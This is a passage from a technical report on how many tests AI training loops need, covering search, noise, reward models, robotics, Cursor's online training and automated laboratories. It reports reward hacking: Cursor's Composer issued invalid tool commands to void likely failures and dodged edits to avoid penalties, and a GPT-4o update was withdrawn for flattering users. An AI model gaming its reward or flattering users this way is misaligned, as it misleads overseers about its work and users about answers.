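| Early in pretraining | not given | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of main pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly afterwards, on more specialized text | 13.5% | not given | 26.8 points |

Four of the eight runs behind the last figure finished between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was unstable. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

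The version from early in pretraining gained almost nothing even from correct rewards, so good verdicts weren't enough to make up for missing skills.

### Picking the best of N attempts

The simplest search makes *N* attempts and keeps the best. To see how far this moves the output from what the generator normally produces, we can rank each possible answer by the fraction *u* of the generator's normal output that is worse, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An ordinary attempt is equally likely to have any rank. The best of *N* attempts has probability density N uᴺ⁻¹, so answers near the very top become *N* times as common.

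The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers:

∫₀¹ N uᴺ⁻¹ log(N uᴺ⁻¹) du = log N − (N − 1)/N nats

A nat is about 1.44 bits. Tied scores make the shift smaller, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this expression as an upper bound. The bound is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 attempts, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 12.8 for the best of a million. Beyond the first few attempts, each tenfold increase adds only about 2.3 nats.

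Distillation can overcome these diminishing returns. Suppose training could make the generator reproduce its best-of-100 distribution perfectly. Picking the best of 100 attempts from the trained generator would then be equivalent to picking the best of 10,000 from the original, so two rounds of 100 tests would achieve as much as 10,000 tests without distillation.

Real training has to learn from winning answers on many problems and apply what they have in common to new ones, because it can't copy a whole distribution from one winning answer. The saving in evaluations depends on how well this works and on how accurate the scores are, since picking the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for lucky errors.

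### The value of a better generator

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. Raising *p* from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore cuts the average from a million attempts to 100.

Better search can't save nearly as many tests as a better generator can when tests only pass or fail and nothing distinguishes the untested candidates. If one candidate in a million works, a search that never repeats a test finds it after about 500,000 tests on average, half as many as random guessing with repeats. In the Go reruns, KataGo used about a fifth as many games as ELF OpenGo, a much smaller saving than the 10,000-fold saving from the better generator.

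*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) treats the same problem as finding a hidden answer of *k* bits. If all answers are equally likely and a verifier only accepts or rejects complete answers, a learner needs 2ᵏ − 1 verifications to be certain of the answer, or 1,048,575 for 20 bits. Each bit of relevant information from elsewhere halves that number, so ten bits would reduce it to 1,023. In these terms, the 10,000-fold improvement in the generator corresponds to only about 13 bits, provided they help identify the answer.

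A model also has to be able to use the information. Yueksel trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on tasks where the exact amount of useful information was known. Within fixed training budgets, the transformer used all the information when the hidden state had 5 dimensions and none when the state had 11.

The outside information can be just a few worked answers, like the 50 borrowed solutions that Chen and colleagues used to start their small model on the polygon problem.

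Search can help much more when tests show partial progress. Imagine a lock with 20 switches. If a test shows only whether the lock opens, finding the combination could take over a million tries. If it shows how many switches are right, flipping them one at a time takes about 20. A surrogate that predicts partial progress can also raise *p* for the laboratory by ruling out bad candidates before anyone tests them.

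### The effect of noise

When results are noisy, some of the surprise in each one comes from chance. Suppose a researcher doesn't know whether a process succeeds 50% or 55% of the time, and considers both equally likely. The outcome of one trial has almost one bit of entropy, but it provides only about 0.0018 bits of information about which rate is correct.

To compare two success rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, the usual approximation for the number of trials per option is

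n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the options are equal (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power).

| Success rates compared | Trials per option |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 384 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 3,120 trials in total. If measurement errors reversed a random 10% of the results, the difference would shrink from five percentage points to four, and the total would rise to about 4,880 trials, or 2,440 for each option.

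A training loop doesn't need this much certainty about every attempt. AlphaZero could learn from single games between nearly equal players because errors in individual results partly cancel out over many updates. The larger numbers apply when someone has to decide whether one option, or one version of the generator, is better than another.

False positives are a greater problem when successes are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates work, and a test passes all of those but also 5% of the rest. It produces 100 true passes and 495 false ones, so about five in six passes are wrong. Repeating the test on those 595 leaves 100 true passes and about 25 false ones, and adds about 6% to the number of tests. This assumes the errors are independent, but a contaminated sample could give the same wrong result twice.

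Noise also makes it more valuable to choose tests one at a time. Yueksel gives an example with two possible answers, a main test that is sometimes wrong, and two follow-up tests that can each rule out one answer but sometimes fail to. If each test has a 10% error rate, a researcher who runs the main test and then chooses the follow-up that could contradict its result is wrong 1% of the time. A researcher who has to run one follow-up before the main test is wrong at least 5% of the time. Running both follow-ups first also lowers the error to 1%, but takes an extra test. A laboratory that tests in large rounds can therefore need more tests to reach the same accuracy, even though it finishes sooner.

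### How many problems the theory requires

Recent theory also addresses whether an RLVR-trained model will do as well on new problems as on its training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's average reward on new problems of the same kind falls below its measured average on the training problems by no more than

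Δ (1 + 1/√n) √[(C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ)) ÷ 2m]

Here *m* is the number of distinct problems, *n* is the number of attempts per problem used to measure the average, *C* is the size in bits of the compressed change to the model, and Δ is the range of the reward. The fewer bits it takes to describe the change, the less it can memorize about individual problems.

For a 200-bit change, 10,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, with pass-or-fail rewards and 95% confidence, the possible shortfall is about 11 percentage points. Unlimited attempts at the same problems would reduce it only to about 9 points, while four times as many problems would reduce it to 5.5.

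The formula counts the attempts used to measure the finished model, not those used to train it, so the result doesn't show how many rollouts training needs. To make the bound useful, Zhu and colleagues heavily compressed the changes that training made to their models. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of ordinary LoRA training, and the resulting guarantees were within 6% to 11% of their measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

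The theorem can cover random test results if the randomness keeps the same distribution. It doesn't cover an environment that changes between training and use, such as a laboratory whose instruments drift or whose supplier changes a reagent.

*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives the minimum number of rollouts needed for each improvement during training. Late in training, with the permitted size of each update fixed, this minimum doubles when the available improvement halves, so each unit of improvement takes four times as many rollouts. In Khatri and colleagues' learning curves, the last few points of improvement also took a large share of the run.

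### Known rules and unknown facts

The rules of Go determine the winner of any finished game, and a computer with unlimited time could work out perfect play from them without any training games. Lean's rules likewise determine whether a proof is valid, and in ordinary mathematics the question already determines the answer. So AlphaZero's self-play produced almost no new information, as the term is usually defined.

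Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this definition misses something because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose a measure called epiplexity. It is the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among the models that an observer with limited computing power can run. The total description includes both the model and whatever it fails to predict.

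By this measure, computation can create information. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules about neighbouring cells produce shapes that travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could simply apply the rules, but one with limited computing power does better to learn about the shapes. AlphaZero similarly turned computation into knowledge about good positions. A program that can't work out who will win still learns something from the result, so the one-bit limit applies to the result, but the program can also learn by computing more.

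A laboratory experiment can supply a fact that no amount of computation could derive from existing knowledge. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 10% of 10,000 compounds bind to a target and nothing about a compound helps predict whether it binds. Finding all the binders would take 10,000 tests, however good the generator. Real compounds share features, so results for some help predict results for others, but the model still needs enough results to learn how those features relate to binding.

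If this distinction is right, extra computation should replace outcomes more easily when the rules are known. The evidence from earlier sections is broadly consistent with this. In MiniZero's Othello runs, more search replaced most of the games. Surrogates seem to have been poorer substitutes for outcomes in MuZero's *Gravitar* runs and TTT-Discover's work on the AMD chip. These systems differed in many ways, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

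*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) similarly distinguishes simulation, where computation and model size are the bottlenecks, from real environments, where data is often the limiting factor. Laboratories, which have facts to discover as well as skills to learn, could therefore need more evaluations than the historical budgets suggest.

They could also be too high. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games were one way to compute the consequences of known rules, so their number doesn't measure how many facts were missing. A generator with a lot of chemical knowledge might need only a few measurements to choose between its remaining hypotheses, and an instrument can return thousands of numbers from one experiment.

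Known physical laws also determine many laboratory outcomes, at least approximately, so simulation can replace some experiments when it is accurate and takes a practical amount of computation. Problems in the same laboratory can differ in whether they meet these conditions. Computation alone won't reveal an impurity in a sample or the unmeasured state of a cell.

Even when the data contain enough information, a practical method may not be able to extract it. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, review many problems where every known efficient algorithm needs more data or a stronger signal than the theoretical minimum. One is finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network, where efficient methods seem to need the group to be far larger than a method with unlimited computation would. A laboratory may therefore have to run more experiments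 than it would estimate by counting missing bits. It would be using extra data to make up for limited computation, the reverse of what AlphaZero did.

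## Systems trained on physical outcomes, user behaviour and human judgements

Some developers have trained generators on verdicts that no computer could work out, such as whether a robot folded a shirt properly or which of two answers a person preferred. Robots that had already learned from human demonstrations improved at a task after 600 to 2,000 real attempts, whereas AlphaGo Zero played thousands of times as many games. The code editor Cursor, by contrast, receives over 400 million requests a day from its users. Careful human judgements are harder to collect, so developers usually train a reward model to imitate them. This works until the generator learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

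### Robot grasping without demonstrations

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained robot arms at Google to pick unfamiliar objects out of a bin. Seven robots made about 580,000 attempts over four months. After each attempt, the robot dropped whatever it was holding, and a program compared camera images from before and after the drop to see whether an object had appeared. The robots could therefore work unattended at night and at weekends. During business hours, people changed the objects every four hours.

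A neural network estimated how likely each possible movement was to end in a successful grasp. Before every movement, the program used the network to score 64 random candidates, then another 64 close to the best six. An attempt could take 20 movements, so the network might score 2,560 candidates for each real outcome. Like AlphaGo Zero's value network, it provided estimates that the search used instead of real tests.

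Trained on the 580,000 attempts alone, the system had a success rate of 87% on new objects. Adding 28,000 attempts, which the latest version of the system made during training, raised the rate to 96%. The added attempts made up less than 5% of the data, and failures fell by over two-thirds, although some of the gain may have come from the extra training. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new attempts corrected the network's overly high ratings of some grasps.

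The system started with little prior knowledge. A hand-written program that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time made the first attempts, and the learned system took over once its success rate reached 50%. Kalashnikov and colleagues put the total at about 800 robot-hours, or five seconds per attempt. That seems very fast for an arm making up to 20 movements per attempt, so the true total may be higher.

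### Hundreds of attempts after pretraining

Most recent work starts with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained one at the robotics company Physical Intelligence on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then improved it on individual tasks with a method called RECAP. One round works like this:

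1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts, an expert takes control to correct mistakes. People label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success at any moment in an attempt.
3. A program uses these predictions to mark each action as good or bad. Usually about 40% of the robot's own actions count as good, along with all of the expert's corrections.
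4. The main model trains on all the actions together with their marks. When the robot next runs, the program asks the model for good actions.

The second network lets one verdict on an attempt provide a separate mark for each action. The robot takes 50 actions a second, so a 200-second attempt yields 10,000 marks.

| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
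| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 2 | 50% more successes per hour |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | not given | Successes per hour more than doubled |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | 1 | Successes per hour more than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 1,200 | 720 | 2 | Successes per hour doubled |
| Folding one T-shirt to a strict standard | 1,200 | 0 | 2 | 97% success |

The five tasks took about 5,300 attempts, a thousandth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total. (The appendix gives somewhat different figures for the last task, and describes the 600 unassisted box attempts in each round as demonstrations.)

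Amin and colleagues don't report how long the attempts took, but the time limits give a maximum. At up to 200 seconds each, 600 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts would take at most 33 robot-hours, or about eight hours on the four robots used. The 1,920 box attempts, at up to ten minutes each, would take three robots at most 107 hours. Resetting the task between attempts would add to both figures.

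The attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts also tested the current model, so measuring its performance required no extra work. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, played hundreds of thousands of separate games to measure performance.

On the same laundry data, RECAP did far better than PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for language models. PPO works best with new attempts after every few updates, which a handful of robots can't supply. RECAP trains on everything collected so far, including the demonstrations.

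In box assembly, the number of successes per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. A team that could run only one round would have concluded that the method didn't work.

These small totals depend heavily on the demonstrations. Even if each demonstration lasted ten minutes, 10,000 hours of them would contain 60,000, and Amin and colleagues added more for each task before the first round. The robot could already fold T-shirts and shorts reliably, so practice mainly made it faster. QT-Opt used over 100 times as many attempts to learn one skill almost from scratch. It also used older methods and had to handle a much wider range of objects, so demonstrations may not explain the whole difference.

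### Smaller updates and larger fleets

Training only a small part of the system can make practice faster still. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), also at Physical Intelligence, prepared a large model briefly with demonstrations and then left it unchanged. They trained two small networks to adjust the movements it proposed and to judge the results. Practice on four precise tasks, including plugging in an Ethernet cable, took between a few minutes and a few hours per task. Success on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%. This fits the theoretical argument that a small number of verdicts carry too little information to require changes throughout a large model. But only the small networks learned from the practice, so the large model was no better at its next task.

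In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the main model itself, using 16 two-armed robots and a large store of earlier robot data. A single model learned all eight tasks, which included restocking groceries and brewing tea, and reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of real practice. If 16 robots worked for four hours without a break and averaged four minutes per attempt, they would make 960 attempts. That is similar to the totals for individual tasks at Physical Intelligence, though shorter tasks would allow more.

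The largest fleet had 96 robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method that imitates only successful attempts but uses failures to decide which parts of those attempts to practise. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended. It searches for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet, then trains more often on what those robots did.

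On a phone-packaging task, this raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. Failures fell from 25 to 2 in tests of 120 attempts each, run on two robots that had supplied no training data. The system had first learned from human demonstrations and corrections, but an expert no longer had to supply actions in this final stage.

More robots can shorten the wait without reducing the number of attempts. *SOP* (2026) compared one, two and four robots and found that the time to reach 80% success fell roughly in proportion to the number of robots. In the 96-robot run, something broke or stopped every 22 minutes on average, but these faults took up 1.3% of robot time because the other robots kept working.

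In the 96-robot run, people still had to label each outcome and reset the scene, so human work grew with the number of attempts. QT-Opt avoided most of this work because a camera could check each result, and the dropped object was ready for another attempt. A laboratory would have a similar advantage if instruments could read its results and machines could prepare the next samples.

### Code suggestions tested on users

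Cursor's editor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and sometimes suggests it. The programmer either presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. Either response gives Cursor an evaluation of the suggestion at almost no extra cost, because the programmer was already using the product.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains the model on these responses. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

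0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. At that rate, it received as many requests every 18 minutes as the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests if they arrived at an even pace. Many requests produce no visible suggestion, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't report how many responses or updates the training used, so these figures show only how much feedback was available.

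The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit seems to have come from leaving out unwanted suggestions, which makes the editor less distracting but is weaker evidence that the model learned to write code it couldn't write before.

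*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Each update used billions of tokens from real interactions, and Cursor could release a new version about every five hours. If an interaction averaged 20,000 tokens, two billion tokens would represent 100,000 interactions. Users usually responded within an hour of a proposed edit.

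In a comparison with the previous version, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues describe the feedback as noisy and say progress requires large batches. Detecting an improvement this small also takes many results. If half of edits stayed before the change and the 2.28% is relative, the usual sample-size formula gives about 30,000 edits for each version. Few laboratories could collect that many results as quickly as Cursor can.

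User feedback was also only part of Composer's training. Cursor trains its coding models mainly in simulated programming environments and runs automated tests on each new version before release. It built a later version, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's open-source model Kimi K2.5, and generated more complex environments to train it.

This approach suits products with many users, quick responses and harmless mistakes, such as a bad suggestion that wastes a second or two of a user's time. A bad drug, by contrast, may seriously hurt a patient. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because programmers sometimes accept code that contains a bug.

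### Stretching human judgements with a reward model

Asking people to judge attempts one by one would be too slow for most training runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead used human judgements to train a reward model. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour. The reward model learned to give the preferred clips higher scores. If it gives two clips total scores of *r₁* and *r₂*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

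exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Reinforcement learning then used these scores in place of a person or the game's own score.

With about 700 human comparisons per task, simulated robots learned to move nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took about 5,500 comparisons each, with more uneven results. The judges saw less than 1% of what the programs did and spent between half an hour and five hours on each experiment.

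People had to keep making judgements during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model hadn't been trained on this behaviour, so it hadn't learned to predict that people would dislike it. New judgements can correct such errors, much as QT-Opt's last 28,000 attempts corrected its estimates of grasp success.

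OpenAI used the same approach on language models in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. The model first learned to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. People then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the model was trained by reinforcement learning on 256,000 of its own answers, which the reward model scored in 500 rounds of 512.

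The number of human judgements depends on whether we count rankings or the comparisons within them. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The rankings covered roughly 130,000 to 300,000 answers, about as many as the reward model scored in this run. The reward model's main advantage was speed, because people didn't have to grade a new batch before each of the 500 rounds. OpenAI could also reuse it to train models of different sizes.

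The human judgements were noisy, with two labellers agreeing on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. But averaged over many prompts, they were good enough to train a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model whose answers people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Most of InstructGPT's ability came from GPT-3, so the number of rankings indicates how much feedback it took to redirect a model that was already capable.

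### When optimization outruns the reward model

A generator trained against a reward model eventually finds answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Testing with people would have taken too many judgements, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

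The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original, which measures how far optimization has moved it. The gold score followed these curves:

- for picking the best of many answers, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d)

Here *α* measures the initial benefit and *β* how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The first curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second falls more slowly after its peak, but reinforcement learning moves the model much further.

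More data and larger reward models raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. That figure is specific to this setting, but it shows that a surrogate may need many real evaluations before it can replace any. The experiment also treats the gold model as perfect, so it doesn't measure how soon real people would notice the decline.

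Later systems had the same problem outside controlled experiments. DeepSeek used its helpfulness reward model only near the end of R1's training because longer use made the model worse at programming. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings came from real users, but they measured short-term approval, which was a poor surrogate for the usefulness of an answer.

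Composer learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

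Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people notice when the work isn't done. That is plausible for failures users can see within an hour. But a laboratory that rewards good results on a quick binding test might not discover until much later that its best-scoring compounds are toxic.

### Protein generators and laboratory results

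Many projects that alternate between AI and laboratory work don't retrain the generator. In *Rapid in silico directed evolution by a protein language model with EVOLVEpro* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024), for example, laboratory measurements train only a much smaller surrogate model. The protein language model, which has learned patterns from natural protein sequences, stays unchanged and converts each candidate into a list of numbers. The surrogate learns to predict activity from those numbers and selects the next variants to test. Some proteins improved as much as 100-fold, in as few as four rounds.

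Genentech's *Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning* (Frey, Hötzel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines several generators with models that predict the properties of their designs. Over four rounds, the researchers tested more than 1,800 antibody variants against four disease-related targets. Some bound 3 to 100 times more strongly than the starting antibodies, which came from immunized animals. The system both generated and ranked designs, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better generators and how much from better selection.

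In *Functional Alignment of Protein Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Blalock, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) trained the generator with a method like InstructGPT's, using laboratory measurements in place of human rankings. They first trained a surrogate model on existing brightness measurements for variants of CreiLOV, a small fluorescent protein. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the protein language model ESM-2 to produce sequences that the surrogate predicted would be bright. The researchers made some of the new designs, which included the brightest CreiLOV variants reported up to that time.

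That result shows that laboratory data can improve a generator as well as a method for choosing among its proposals. But the training data came from earlier experiments on a well-studied protein, and ESM-2 had already learned from millions of natural sequences. The project therefore tested only one round of using measurements to improve a generator, whereas AlphaZero kept learning from new games as its play improved.

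## How many experiments laboratories and trials can run

A pooled biological assay can measure the stability of up to 900,000 proteins in a week. A robotic laboratory took six months to test about 30,000 chemical mixtures, and a late-stage drug trial can take several years to produce one result. These fields also differ in how often researchers can look at the results and choose the next tests, which can limit a search-and-distill system well before the number of tests does. Running 10,000 tests in one batch allows one update of the generator, while running them in 100 batches of 100 allows a hundred updates.

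### Fewer tests with more rounds

Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest temperature at which a reaction works, to the nearest degree, within a range of 1,000 degrees. Each test shows whether the reaction works at one temperature. With *k* evenly spaced tests in a round, the chemist can narrow the range by a factor of k + 1, so *r* rounds are enough if

(k + 1)ʳ ≥ 1,000.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Time at one round a week |
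|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 1 week |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 weeks |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 weeks |

Splitting the work into two rounds removes 94% of the tests. Each further round saves fewer tests and adds another week, so the best plan depends on how much saving tests matters compared with saving time.

Real searches are noisier and usually less orderly, but a generator has a similar problem. In a single large batch, the generator makes every proposal before it has learned anything from the tests. In the idealised case from the theory section, where training perfectly reproduces the best of 100 attempts, two rounds of 100 tests achieve as much as one round of 10,000.

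Rounds can also be too small. If 1% of proposals succeed, a batch of 100 contains no successes 37% of the time, which leaves the generator little to learn from.

A laboratory can keep its equipment busy by starting new tests before the old ones finish, but this doesn't make each test any shorter. If each test takes two years, a programme that starts one every month could complete about a hundred in ten years, but at most five could run in sequence, with each building on the result of the last.

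### The A-Lab's 353 recipes

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix ingredients, heat them in furnaces and examine the product's crystal structure by X-ray diffraction. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lab tested 353 recipes for 57 target materials in 17 days, or about 21 recipes a day.

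The furnaces probably limited how fast the A-Lab could work. Each X-ray scan takes eight minutes, so 21 scans take less than three hours. A furnace batch has to warm up slowly, stay hot for four hours and cool down. The four furnaces hold eight samples each, but the A-Lab grouped recipes for the same target because they needed the same temperature. Each target usually had no more than five recipes at first. One batch of five per furnace per day would give 20 recipes a day, close to the actual rate.

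At 21 a day, the A-Lab could test about 7,600 recipes a year, but Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplement that it processed 2,455 samples over a year and a half, or about 1,600 a year. The daily rate from a short campaign is therefore a poor guide to a year's output. The average fault rate was only 3.9%, so faults don't seem to explain the difference. The laboratory may have had less work to do, or its builders may have been changing it.

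The recipes for one target often depended on earlier results. For a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, the laboratory worked through five steps:

1. It tried four recipes from the literature at 1,100 °C, which produced glassy samples with little of the target.
2. It tried the same four at 800 °C and found that all of them formed two compounds that had little tendency to react further.
3. It tried two new combinations of ingredients at 800 °C, and one formed something different.
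4. It heated both combinations to 900 °C, where the promising one produced a more reactive compound.
5. It heated that one to 1,000 °C and obtained the target with a yield of 75%.

That makes 13 tests in five rounds. At roughly a day per round, the A-Lab could have run about 17 rounds on any one target in its 17-day run, though it worked on many targets at once.

Feedback from tests accounted for only six of the 36 materials the A-Lab made. Those six came from recipes revised after failures, while the other 30 came from recipes that a model had proposed from the literature before any testing. The revision program keeps a list of reactions between pairs of compounds and skips a recipe if the list already shows what it would produce. This can remove up to 80% of the possible tests for a target. The program doesn't retrain the recipe model.

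### The dispute over the new materials

The A-Lab paper originally claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets, plus two more made with human help. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. They argued that the software had misidentified most of the products and that the rest were already known.

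Their main objection is that the predicted materials had each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, and the result may be a material that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already-known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. X-ray diffraction can't always distinguish the two arrangements, particularly when the elements have similar numbers of electrons.

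In *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues later acknowledged that readers had misunderstood their claim of novelty, which meant that the materials were new to the prediction system, not necessarily to science. They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake, then checked the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The corrected paper also counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

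The dispute matters for a training loop because these errors wouldn't average out. Scanning a sample again gives the same ambiguous pattern, so resolving it takes a different instrument or an expert. A generator rewarded for diffraction matches could learn to favour materials that the software tends to misidentify. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. By that count, the A-Lab attempted 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their targets. These successes support 36 confirmed syntheses but no established discovery of a new material.

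### Six rounds of cell-free protein synthesis

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran far more tests, because each one needed only a drop of liquid. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to look for cheaper mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, extract from broken-up cells, and chemicals that supply energy and building blocks. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, robots filled them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. A plate normally held 78 mixtures in four wells each, and the other wells were used for calibration and controls.

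| Round | Plates | Different mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 |

These rounds total 480 plates and 28,008 mixtures, although Smith and colleagues give 29,527 mixtures for the same 480 plates. Their discussion gives 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, which may include follow-up tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also uses the 36,000 figure, but in one place calls the mixtures "reactions". With four wells per mixture, 36,000 mixtures would be 144,000 physical reactions, which fits the paper's figure of almost 150,000 data points.

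The campaign took six months, or about a month per round, and the last three rounds took two months. Most reactions needed only 20 hours to run. Between rounds, people did work that the robots couldn't do: they bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, changed the DNA and improved the cell extract. This work probably took up much of the remaining time, so faster reactions would have added few rounds.

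The ingredients of the cheapest mixture cost about $1,280 a litre, or less than three cents for a 20-microlitre reaction and about ten cents for four repeats. These figures exclude plates, robots and staff, and earlier mixtures cost more.

At first, repeated measurements of the same mixture often varied by more than 40% of their average. After the researchers changed some of the stock solutions, the typical variation fell to 17%. Averaging four independent repeats would halve that to 8.5%, precise enough to find large improvements but not to rank similar mixtures.

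Yields in the small wells were also an imperfect guide to yields in larger reactions, which get more oxygen. Of the six best mixtures, the one with the highest yield in the wells came second to last in 2-millilitre tubes. The tube yields were close enough that chance could explain their order, but in that case mixtures with different yields in the wells performed almost the same at the larger scale.

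The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. It's hard to tell how much of this reduction came from learning over the six rounds. The largest improvement came in round 3, when GPT-5 also gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and the improved DNA and cell extract came into use. Smith and colleagues say the campaign produced enough data to support reinforcement learning, but don't describe any retraining of GPT-5. They optimized the mixture for only one protein. When they tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, six gave a clearly visible yield.

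### Pooled assays and what they can measure

A robot that tests each candidate in its own well needs more wells for more candidates. A pooled assay avoids this by testing all of them in the same tube. Tsuboyama, Dauparas and colleagues (2023), in *Mega-scale experimental analysis of protein folding stability in biology and design*, measured how firmly small proteins hold their folded shape:

1. They ordered a library of DNA molecules, each encoding one protein.
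2. They made the proteins in a cell-free mixture that leaves each one attached to a copy of its own DNA.
3. They added an enzyme that cuts unfolded proteins much faster than folded ones, at a range of concentrations.
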